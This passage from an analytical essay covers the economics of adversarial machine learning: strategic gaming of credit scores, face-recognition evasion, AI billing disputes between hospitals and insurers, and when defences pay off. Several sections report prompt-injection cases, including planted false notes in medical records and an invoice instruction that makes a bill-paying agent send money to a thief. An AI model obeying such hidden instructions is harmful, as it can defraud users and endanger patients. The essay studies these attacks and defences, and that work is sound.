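Acceptance is worth 1 on this scale, so nobody spends more than 1 to get it. A lender that knows the costs can work out how much applicants will change their features and raise its threshold to compensate. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of costs, a lender can learn a rule almost as accurate as the best possible rule against people who game it.

That result assumes that everyone faces the same costs. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) examines what happens when costs differ. Suppose applicants with a true score of 60 or more will repay a loan, and a loan is worth $500 to every applicant. Raising a score by one point costs a richer applicant $25 and a poorer one $50, perhaps because the poorer applicant has less spare cash to move between accounts. Richer applicants will therefore raise their scores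 by up to 20 points, and poorer ones by up to 10. The lender sees only the raised scores and must use the same threshold for everyone.

With 10 applicants from each group at every true score, different thresholds produce the following errors.

| Threshold | Unqualified richer applicants accepted | Unqualified poorer applicants accepted | Qualified poorer applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
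| 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With a threshold of 80, the lender judges every richer applicant correctly, because only those with a true score of at least 60 can afford to reach it. Poorer applicants need a true score of at least 70, so those between 60 and 69 are refused loans they would have repaid. With a threshold of 70, the lender judges every poorer applicant correctly but lends to 100 richer ones who will default. Any threshold from 70 to 80 gives 100 errors in total, but a default usually costs the lender far more than the interest lost by refusing a good loan, so the lender would choose 80.

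Hu and colleagues proved more generally that whenever one group faces higher costs than another, every threshold worth choosing risks wrongly accepting people from the group with lower costs and wrongly rejecting people from the group with higher costs.

The stricter rule also costs qualified people who get the loan. With a threshold of 80, an applicant whose true score is 75 has to spend $125 if they are rich and $250 if they are poor. Before anyone gamed the score, they would have spent nothing. Milli and colleagues call the average of these costs across all qualified people the "social burden". They proved that whenever an institution makes its decisions more accurate by raising its threshold against gaming, it also increases this burden.

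They illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a higher threshold widened the gap between the two groups' burdens. The scores and repayments were real, but the team assumed a cost for each extra point, so the study does not show how much anyone spent.

Helping poorer applicants to raise their scores can backfire. Suppose the lender had set the threshold at 70 to avoid rejecting good customers, then offered to pay half of poorer applicants' costs. Both groups could now raise their scores by up to 20 points, so the lender could judge everyone correctly by raising the threshold to 80. A poorer applicant with a true score of 65 would spend $375 instead of $250, even with the subsidy, and a richer one would spend $375 instead of $125. Hu and colleagues found cases like this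 in which only the lender gained.

These models assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Milli and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) argues for more realistic assumptions about behaviour. The unfairness could be worse than these models suggest, since people with less money often know less about what a lender rewards.

Blame is hard to assign. A borrower who opens an unnecessary credit card to raise their score contributes slightly to a stricter threshold that may shut out somebody poorer. But once the lender has raised the threshold to 80, a qualified applicant with a true score of 75 has to inflate their score too or lose the loan. The lender could avoid some of this by giving less weight to things applicants can easily change without becoming better borrowers, such as the number of cards they hold.

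### Hiding from surveillance

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that a face-recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Security researchers tend to call both of them attackers. But the people a system monitors seldom had a say in its deployment, and opting out can be difficult. Clearview AI, which built a face-search application from internet pictures, required people to send an image of their government identification to opt out.

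Other attacks can help people protect themselves or investigate a system. A photographer could alter pictures of a demonstration so that software would not detect the faces in them. Someone who suspected that a company had trained a model on their photograph could query the model for evidence and perhaps take the company to court. Researchers could copy a lender's secret model to find out whether it relied on race or gender. Defences against these techniques would obstruct that scrutiny, but some would also protect people, because a method that reveals whose photograph a company used to train a model could also reveal whose medical record a hospital used.

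Albert and colleagues also worry that an arms race would leave protesters under more intrusive surveillance than they had at the start. They imagine protesters covering their faces and a government responding with software that can recognise partly hidden ones. The protesters switch to clothing with adversarial patterns, and then to specially printed glasses when the government improves its software again. Eventually the government stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. The team concede that this may seem far-fetched, but each technology already existed in research.

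Anything that hides a protester from face recognition will also hide a robber. This is a good reason not to excuse every evasion, but it does not make the protester's evasion wrong. That depends more on what the system is for and whether people have another way to resist it. Several American cities have banned their police from using face recognition, so campaigners there had a political remedy that people under an authoritarian government lack. The effect on other people also matters. A mask that prevents a match does not implicate anyone else, but glasses that make the software identify the wearer as a particular stranger could send the police to that stranger's home.

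Albert and colleagues want companies that sell these systems to turn away customers with poor human-rights records, and to refuse to strengthen a system against protesters. They admit that such voluntary commitments have had limited success in stopping abuses of commercial spyware. Refusing to strengthen a system against protesters is also difficult in practice, because an update that helps a benefits agency catch fraudsters in disguise may also help a police state recognise protesters in masks.

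### Hospitals and insurers

The *Science* article predicted that billing would become a contest between machines, and both sides now use AI. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites a 2024 survey in which 37 per cent of large American health insurers used AI for prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before some treatments, and 44 per cent used it to process claims. Healthcare Dive reports that a Senate subcommittee found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, a period in which the company introduced a predictive tool called nH Predict. Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana, alleging that algorithms denied them care without human oversight, according to Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* (2025).

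The timing does not prove that the tool caused UnitedHealth's extra refusals, and the refusal rate does not show how many were mistaken. If many were, more doctors will be in the same position as the doctor with the opioid patient.

Hospitals use AI to search notes and test results for conditions they can bill for. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* explains that American hospitals mostly receive a set amount for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis, and that a secondary diagnosis can move the patient into a better-paid category. The association, a federation of insurers, found that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 per cent from 2023 to 2024, and attributes about a fifth of that rise to more intensive coding without a matching increase in care.

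The association now estimates that such coding added $942 million to its members' costs between 2023 and 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of this came from secondary diagnoses, some of which may rest on a single laboratory result. At some hospitals, for example, diagnoses of anaemia rose sharply but blood transfusions did not.

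This is good evidence that bills rose faster than treatment, but weaker evidence of dishonesty. Many people with mild anaemia do not need a transfusion, so the new diagnoses could be correct and still make little difference to care. The association did not show that any particular diagnosis was improper, and one of its executives told CNBC that several factors were involved. An earlier study for the association put the nationwide cost of AI-enabled coding at $2.3 billion over about three years. HFMA (2026), an association for healthcare finance staff, quotes an expert from the hospitals' side who thinks that increase reflects more accurate records. The companies that sell the tools agree, and say hospitals had under-documented their patients' conditions for years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). In its *Fact Sheet* (2026),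 the American Hospital Association calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population.

Christopher Whaley, a health economist quoted by Bot Mutiny, accepts part of each side's case. He says many of the extra diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals used to miss, while others raise the payment without affecting the patient's care. Like the borrower's unnecessary credit card, a diagnosis of the second kind is true but makes the patient look more expensive to treat than they are. None of these studies shows a hospital going further and searching for codes or wording that will fool an insurer's model, which was the attack Finlayson and colleagues feared.

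UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital company HCA expects to save about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. It is unclear whether the country as a whole will spend less, according to KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026), since the tools may only speed up the fight over who gets the money. Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency in charge of Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing at first and save money later, according to Hughes's *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (2026).

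Hospitals also defend themselves by accusing insurers of using automated systems to cut payments and refuse necessary care. That may be true, but adding a marginal diagnosis to one patient's bill does not help another patient whose treatment the insurer refused. Hospitals could instead use AI to contest wrongful refusals. Some hospitals already use it to prepare requests for prior authorisation, according to PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026), and an appeal would draw on much of the same evidence.

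## When is a defence worth its price?

A company pays for a defence whether or not anyone attacks it, so the value of the defence depends on how often attacks happen. Criminals seem to have little need for the computed attacks that are common in the research literature, but they often fool models in simpler ways. Since late 2025, researchers have found thousands of prompt injections on ordinary websites, although most do little harm.

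### How often do attacks happen?

Many research attacks compute a gradient, which shows how changing each part of an input would affect the model's error. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found no gradient-based attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. It also notes that the attackers' tricks in its phishing study, described earlier, had been known for decades.

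Skilled attackers may not need gradients. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing.

The position had changed little by 2026, at least for software that looks for intruders on a computer network. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade such software, and says most defences against such attacks use a lot of resources for what they achieve.

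Criminals have easier options than adversarial attacks. The Binance thieves apparently started with a fake job interview, and RAND expected armies to prefer cheaper methods too. Smith and Ingram describe more than 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024 that could run malicious code when someone loaded them. Ordinary break-ins are also common. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites Verizon's count of 3,809 security incidents at financial companies in the year to October 2025, including 1,300 confirmed data breaches.

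Prompt injection is different because it takes only a sentence of text. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses archived in October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Website owners had planted four fifths of the injections. Many were meant to protect content from AI systems or to expose automated visitors, and the most common type told the model to return random numbers. When the researchers tested such instructions on 13 models, the models followed them at most 8 per cent of the time, and about 1 per cent or less when the page kept its original structure.

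Most of the injections Google found were pranks, attempts to promote a business or attempts to keep AI systems away. A few were fairly unsophisticated attempts to steal data or delete files. The number classed as malicious rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects the scale and sophistication of attacks to grow as AI agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

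Some attackers already have clearer criminal aims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that researchers found instructions designed to commit financial fraud, destroy data or steal access keys. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and thinks this points to organised tools. OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild* summarises a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. That report includes the first observed case of someone evading an AI system that reviews advertisements. These companies sell protection, so they have an interest in reporting threats, but Google's scan also found malicious instructions.

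None of these figures shows how likely a particular hospital or bank is to be attacked. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a dataset of 500 recorded attacks and a study of 89 real-world scenarios, and warns that many attacks go unreported. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found that organisations lacked practical standards for reporting attacks. Formal records also miss weaknesses that developers discuss among themselves. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security discussions about AI projects on two popular developer sites, of which fewer than 0.1 per cent had an official vulnerability number.

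In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, poisoning caused more concern than evasion. But most research is about evasion, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), which also reports that attacks are much more frequent than many practitioners realise.

### What a defence costs

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) measures how much adversarial training reduces performance on clean data, using about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2 per cent were fraudulent. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection and so benefits if customers think stronger detectors are worth buying. The data are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

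The experiment was more realistic than one that treats every column of data as a number to adjust. The simulated fraudster could change the amount or time of a payment, disguise their location or switch to another stolen card. The program then updated the measures that the detector calculates from these details. For example, switching cards reset the count of recent payments on the card to one. The team interviewed fraud experts and assigned each move a cost, which was low for faking a location and high for switching cards.

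Moderate attacks reduced the ordinary detector's performance by about 30 per cent, and the most aggressive ones left it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but reduced performance without an attack by 4 to 7 per cent. That drop was only about 1 per cent on the data the team used to tune one version of the model, so a buyer who relied on a similar test would underestimate how much performance the defence sacrifices.

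Computing can add much more to the cost. In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris estimate that training an ordinary model costs $40 to $100,000, and that training a robust one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. A company that retrains its model every quarter pays the training cost four times a year.

Defences that check the input can work without retraining the model, but they have their own drawbacks. Sakib and colleagues compared several on their medical examination questions. The table shows the results for one team of AI agents, built first on Qwen and then on Llama. Attack success is the percentage of correct answers that changed to the answer the attacker wanted.

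| Defence | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: clean accuracy | Llama: attack success | Llama: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 89.3 | 60.9 | 81.4 |
| Warning added to the instructions | 18.7 | 90.5 | 61.1 | 78.8 |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 18.7 | 89.3 | 36.3 | 81.4 |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 18.3 | 89.3 | 37.0 | 81.4 |
| PromptArmor (removes suspicious text) | 15.0 | 90.7 | 23.9 | 80.4 |
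| Meta-SecAlign (model trained to resist) | – | – | 54.7 | 61.9 |
| Check of opinions against findings | 3.7 | 89.0 | 7.4 | 81.2 |

Meta-SecAlign was not worth using here, because it lowered accuracy by almost 20 points and attack success by only about six. The two detectors give no answer for a flagged record. This counts as a success for the defence, because the attack-success figure includes only answers that changed to the attacker's choice. But a hospital would still need somebody to read that record, and the patient might wait longer. An attacker who wanted to disrupt the hospital could plant obvious instructions in many records to make the tool stop answering.

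The team's own check, which removes opinions that the patient's findings do not support, costs about $2 per 1,000 records. It intervened in about 1 per cent of records without injected text and changed 0.2 per cent of correct answers. But it also removed some useful opinions. When the researchers added a true note pointing to the right answer, accuracy for the Qwen team rose from 89 to 98 per cent, then fell to 93 per cent with the check on. On the hardest questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37 to 83 per cent, and the check reduced it to 52 per cent. The model tended to reject notes containing information it lacked, which are the notes a hospital would most want it to use.

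The check also takes time, because a small model has to label every sentence before a larger one reviews the opinions. The delay may not matter for a routine referral, but it could in an emergency.

### The case against robust models

Raff and colleagues think that most companies should not build robust models yet. Their argument starts with a simple comparison. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one is as accurate under attack as at other times. The two error rates are:

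ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

robust model: 1 − A + z

These are equal when z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth building, even before counting what the company pays for the extra training.

Raff and colleagues then argue that p is close to zero for many attacks. Like RAND's researchers, they think an intruder with full access to a model has easier ways to do damage. In realistic tests, attackers with partial knowledge succeed at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for those with full knowledge. Raff and colleagues consider poisoning an unrealistic threat to the average company, but accept that evasion by an outsider is a realistic one. They recommend privacy techniques against the theft of training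 data.

They suggest several cheaper precautions:

- Put a digital signature on each training example and its label, so that later tampering is easy to detect.
- Make people register before they can query the model, and add rules written by humans.
- Retrain regularly, so that an attack stops working after a while.
- Check a random sample of the model's decisions carefully, to estimate how many are attacks.

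Raff and colleagues discuss a Chinese tax office that used face recognition to verify people who submitted invoices. Fraudsters animated stolen photographs with deepfakes and obtained $77 million. The researchers would have required fingerprints, or registration in person followed by a digital key, instead of making the face recognition robust. They also discuss the antivirus company Cylance, whose product attackers could fool by adding harmless-looking text to a malicious file. Because anyone could buy the product and study it at home, they considered a robust model one of the few workable remedies.

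Their advice has exceptions. They think governments, banks and companies that supply models to many customers may need robust models, because their attackers have more to gain and more resources. This covers much of the finance and military use discussed here. They see less danger for hospitals at present, since criminals can already make money from them with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

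The 94.05 per cent figure also depends on every error costing the same. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a loan to a criminal who moves the money abroad may cost far more than an ordinary bad loan. If an error caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model in their example can lose about 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still break even.

One of their arguments conflicts with their formula. They write that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, which would make it a poor investment because the robust model would be even less accurate. But under the formula, a company can lose up to pA in accuracy before the defence stops being worthwhile, and pA is larger for a more accurate model because an attack can turn more correct answers into wrong ones.

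The team also used its own judgement to estimate how likely each attack is, and its table does not include prompt injection. Someone can hide an instruction in a web page without access to the model or knowledge of how it works, so the low estimate for poisoning does not apply to a language model that reads outside documents.

Adversarial training can be useful even when attackers don't use gradients, because a model trained to resist plausible moves can help against people who guess. Melo and colleagues found that trying random combinations of a fraudster's moves fooled their detector in 20 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on how much the fraudster could change. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best.

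The cheaper precautions have limits too. Retraining on the same data may not remove the shared patterns that Crawford and colleagues studied, and signing an example protects it only from then on. Raff and colleagues expect that attacking models will eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their ordinary security, and they recommend including robustness in long-term plans.

### A fraud filter

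A company can compare the costs and benefits of a defence over a year. It should pay for the defence if:

probability of attack × loss × share prevented > running cost + cost of added errors

A hypothetical payment company handles 10 million online payments a year and loses $100 on each fraud it misses. At the fraud rate in the Feedzai study, 120,000 of those payments would be fraudulent. The study's ordinary detector caught 58 per cent of frauds while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of genuine payments, so it would catch 69,600 of the company's frauds.

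Suppose adversarial training makes the detector catch 5 per cent fewer frauds when nobody is attacking. The 5 per cent is only an approximation, because Melo and colleagues measured performance across a range of settings. The company would miss another 3,480 frauds, which would cost $348,000. If the extra computing and staff cost $150,000, the defence would cost $498,000 a year.

A moderate attack that lasted all year would make the ordinary detector miss 30 per cent of the frauds it normally catches, at a cost of $2,088,000. If the defence prevented 80 per cent of that loss, it would save $1,670,400. The break-even probability is therefore:

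$498,000 / $1,670,400 = 30 per cent

The company should buy the defence if it thinks the chance of such an attack is higher than this. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Assumption | Saving if attacked | Yearly cost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $1,670,400 | $498,000 | 30% |
| The attack reduces the detector to guessing | $5,472,000 | $498,000 | 9% |
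| The defence loses 7% of catches, not 5% | $1,670,400 | $637,200 | 38% |
| The company stops the attack after three months | $417,600 | $498,000 | Never worth it |
| Attackers adapt, so the defence prevents only 20% of the loss | $417,600 | $498,000 | Never worth it |

The company will seldom know the probability of an attack well enough to be sure that the defence is worth its price. On average, the defence loses about $331,000 a year if the true figure is 10 per cent, but saves about $504,000 if it is 60 per cent. The figure should count only attacks that go beyond the tricks in the detector's training data, because the detector has already learned from those. It may therefore not be high, even though fraudsters try new tricks all the time.

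A defence that stops known attacks may fail against an attacker who has studied it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and got around seven of them. Many had made the gradient hard to compute but had not removed the weakness. A buyer should therefore ask how a defence performed against people who knew about it and tried to beat it.

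### A medical screening tool

The costs are different for a hospital. Suppose a tool reads 100,000 records a year to find patients who need an urgent referral, and performs like the Qwen team in the table. The check by Sakib and colleagues would cost $200 to run, but it would create about 179 new errors by changing 0.2 per cent of the correct answers. If each error costs $500 in staff time and repeated tests, the defence costs about $90,000 a year, almost all of it from the added errors.

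Suppose an attacker plants a false note in 200 records. Without the check, about 48 correct answers change to the one the attacker wants, and with it about seven do. If each of these errors costs $500, the check saves about $21,000 and is not worth buying even if an attack is certain. But the attacker decides what the wrong answer is and may choose a dangerous one. At $10,000 per error, the check saves about $413,000 and is worth buying if the probability of an attack is above 22 per cent. If some of the errors killed patients and the average cost was $100,000, that threshold would fall to about 2 per cent.

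The loss of true notes could again make the defence not worth its price. If 10 per cent of the records contained an opinion as useful as the true notes in the experiment, and the check reduced accuracy on those records by five percentage points, it would cause another 500 errors. The yearly cost would rise to about $340,000, and the break-even probability, at $10,000 per harmful error, would rise to 82 per cent. The examination questions are shorter and tidier than real records, so a hospital would need to measure the loss of accuracy on its own records.

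Sakib and colleagues also tested an attacker who could see the system's answer and rewrite the false note up to five times. With the most effective type of note, the attack succeeded against the Qwen team in 77 per cent of cases without the check and 31 per cent with it. In the hospital example, that means about 138 harmful errors without the check and 55 with it. Against this attacker, the check prevents a smaller share of the damage, 60 per cent instead of 86 per cent, but it saves more money because the attack does much more damage. The break-even probability falls from 22 to 11 per cent, again at $10,000 per harmful error.

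So an attacker's adaptation can make a defence more worthwhile, even though it makes the hospital less safe. With the defence in place, the adapted attack still causes 55 errors, more than the 48 that the simpler attack caused with no defence. Hiding the tool's answers from outsiders might help more, since this attacker needs to see them to improve the note.

The random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend could help a hospital estimate how often its records are attacked. If it examined 1,500 randomly chosen records and found no manipulation, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.2 per cent of its records had been attacked. But the estimate holds only if the reviewers can recognise a false note that reads like a doctor's opinion, and a clean sample from last year does not rule out an attack next year.

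## Who ends up paying for attacks and defences?

The totals in the fraud-filter and hospital examples combine costs and savings as if they all fell to one organisation. But when a payment company stops an honest purchase, a shop loses the sale, and when a hospital's tool misses a disease, the patient gets sicker. An organisation choosing a defence mostly counts its own costs and may ignore the losses and harm to others.

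### Uneven accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's average accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the average can hide large differences between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network on a standard collection of small photographs, once normally and once on attacked images. Each of the collection's ten classes has the same number of photographs, so the model had equal practice with all of them. The table shows the error rates for two hard classes and two easy ones.

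| Class | No attack, normal training | No attack, adversarial training | Under attack, normal training | Under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 100 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 100 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 100 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 100 | 34.3 |

The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered cat pictures by 23.5 percentage points and raised it on attacked ones by 17.3 points. For car pictures, the loss was 4.3 points and the gain was 65.7. The defence therefore reduces total errors on car pictures if attackers alter more than about 6 per cent of them, but on cat pictures only if they alter more than about 58 per cent.

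Ordinary errors roughly tripled for both cats and cars, but robust training does not always multiply errors equally across classes. Xu and colleagues proved that in a simple case with two classes, one more spread out than the other, it makes the model worse on the harder class and better on the easier one. If the defence did multiply errors equally, it would still do the most harm where they were already common.

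To see why, suppose a lender gives each applicant one score. Applicants who will default average −2, with a standard deviation of 1. Those who will repay average 2, with a standard deviation of 2 because their jobs and incomes vary more. If the two groups are the same size, a cut-off of −0.34 produces the fewest errors. A lender that prepares for an attacker who can push any score by 1 in the misleading direction has to plan as if the averages were −1 and 1, which raises the best cut-off to 0.24.

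| | Ordinary cut-off | Robust cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused, no attack | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Defaulters accepted, no attack | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Good borrowers refused, under attack | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Defaulters accepted, under attack | 25.5% | 10.8% |

The robust cut-off makes slightly fewer errors in total under attack. It does this by refusing more good borrowers, who are worse off with the defence whether or not anyone attacks.

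Xu and colleagues compared kinds of picture, but they worried that a robust face-recognition system might protect some ethnic communities less than others. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) compared groups of people, using models with ordinary training. They estimated how far each picture lay from the model's decision boundary, the point at which its answer changes. They use the term "robustness bias" for cases where one group's pictures tend to lie closer to the boundary, which makes it easier for an attacker to change the model's answers about that group.

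An accuracy test can miss that one group is more vulnerable to attack than another. In one invented example, two classifiers get every case right, but an attack of a certain size could change the first classifier's answer for 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. The same size of attack could change the second classifier's answer for 30 per cent of each group.

The team then looked at models that guess a person's age group from a photograph, a task they consider flawed and used only as a demonstration. In UTKFace, a public collection of faces, pictures labelled Black tended to be easier to attack across all the models, and those labelled Asian harder. Some age groups were easier to attack in one model and harder in another, so a buyer would have to test the particular model. This kind of bias can matter even without an attacker, because bad lighting can also push a picture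 across the boundary.

Researchers have tried to spread the errors of robustly trained models more evenly. Xu and colleagues proposed limiting how far the error for any class may exceed the average. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a significant improvement with another method, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still describes the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) tests combinations of fairness methods and adversarial training on records about people, including data on reoffending, and reports some results separately for Black and white people. A lender could also compare results by group before adopting a robust model.

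### Honest customers turned away

The payment company in the earlier example handles 9.88 million genuine payments a year and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. If it declines every payment it flags, it turns away 98,800 genuine payments a year, even before it adds a defence.

Adversarial training made its detector miss another 3,480 frauds, worth $348,000. Suppose the company makes the detector more sensitive to catch those frauds again, and the share of genuine payments it declines rises to 1.2 per cent. That stops another 19,760 honest purchases. If the company earns a $1 fee on each payment and the shop makes $20 on each sale, the result is:

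- The company saves $348,000 in fraud and loses $19,760 in fees, so it gains about $328,000.
- The shops lose $395,200 if every customer gives up.

The company gains from the change, but everyone combined loses about $67,000, not counting the trouble it causes customers. If half the customers paid some other way, the shops would lose only half as much and the change would be worthwhile overall. The company has little reason to find out whether they do, because its own gain is about the same either way.

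Customers aren't affected equally either. When a payment is blocked, a customer with a second card loses a minute, but one without may have to leave a prescription at the pharmacy. People who travel a lot or have irregular incomes are probably stopped more often because their spending looks unusual, much as the good borrowers with widely spread scores were in the lending example.

### Small hospitals and lenders

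Some defences cost about the same for a small organisation as for a large one. If extra computing and specialist staff cost $150,000 a year, a lender that makes 100,000 loans a year pays $1.50 per loan, while one that makes 1,000 pays $150.

Checking for attacks also costs a small hospital more for each record it holds. The hospital in the earlier example had to examine about 1,500 of its 100,000 records. A hospital with 5,000 records would have to examine about 1,300 for the same level of confidence. At ten minutes a record and $100 an hour, the large hospital spends about 25 cents for each record it holds and the small one about $4.30.

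This doesn't apply to every defence. The running cost of the check that Sakib and colleagues built depends on the number of records, so a small hospital would pay less. But the hospital would still have to test the check on its own records, and it might not employ anyone who could.

A small organisation can leave security to its supplier, which spreads the cost over many customers. The organisation then depends on how much the supplier chooses to spend and on the contract's terms for losses.

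### Losses passed on by contract

Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability, commonly at about a year's fees. If a hospital pays $50,000 a year for an AI tool and an attack costs it $1 million, this cap leaves the hospital with $950,000 of the loss. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate better terms, but a rural clinic will usually have to accept the standard ones. The hospital may then raise its prices, passing part of the loss to patients and their insurers, as the lender did to honest borrowers when it raised its interest rate.

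Banks have begun to warn customers that they may bear the losses caused by AI agents. Some agents log in with the customer's password and can then move money. On an earnings call on 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase executives said that customers could be liable if an agent using their login did something they did not want. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that the bank also blocks some services that let agents use customers' passwords.

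Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, anyone who uses an AI agent is responsible for its mistakes, including when it "exceeds the authority you gave it". Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay her bills, and an instruction hidden in an invoice makes it send $2,000 to a thief. Under these terms, she would bear the loss, although she probably never saw the instruction.

The customer may still have a legal claim, because the bank's terms do not remove its legal duties. But Beliūnas (2026) argues in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that sharing a password can shift liability to the customer under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments.

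JPMorgan has a reasonable case, since it did not choose the agent and cannot see what the customer asked the agent to do. Many banks also require customers to sign in themselves, so a customer who hands over a password may have broken the rules. In *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026), a JPMorgan spokesperson says the bank supports sharing data securely through open banking providers, which connect accounts to other services with the customer's permission.

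A customer has no practical way to test whether an AI agent will resist a hidden instruction. Mike Lozanoff, who runs JPMorgan's services for merchants, said it was unclear who would have to correct an agent's mistaken purchase, according to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*.

Citi and Bank of America have also warned customers that they could be liable for losses from AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

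Moving losses to customers can also make a bank less careful. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, compared how American and British banks handled disputes over cash machines. American banks generally had to refund a customer unless they could show she was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore thought the British banks' staff had become careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

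Banks can also limit what an agent can do. Hong describes how the German bank Scalable Capital lets customers use AI models to plan investments, but the customer has to approve each trade and the model cannot make payments or withdraw money. A hidden instruction could still lead the model to suggest a bad trade, but it could not empty the account by itself. EconoTimes reports that some American banks allow or are considering connections that let an agent see an account without moving money, though this also prevents the agent from paying bills.

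### What insurance covers

Companies can insure against some of their losses, but insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect company directors and professionals.

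The exact wording of an insurance policy can decide who pays. An exclusion for generative AI would probably apply to a chatbot that recommends a dangerous drug, but perhaps not to a classifier that misreads a photograph of the retina. Cyber insurance may not cover what other policies exclude, because a policy that covers break-ins may not cover losses caused by a man who fools a face check with a wig.

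Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Cover that depends on average performance suits a model that slowly becomes less accurate, but it may not help much after a targeted attack. In the hospital example, 200 false notes changed about 48 of 100,000 answers to the ones the attacker wanted. Even if some of those 48 patients died, the model's accuracy would fall by less than 0.05 percentage points, which is probably too little to trigger a payment.

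Insurance could encourage prevention if insurers charged careful companies less. To do that, insurers need to know which precautions reduce losses, but companies share little of that information. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising the workshop that Musser and colleagues reported on, notes that organisations may lack the incentive to identify and disclose attacks. Even when they find a weakness or see an attack, they rarely tell their competitors, suppliers or customers.

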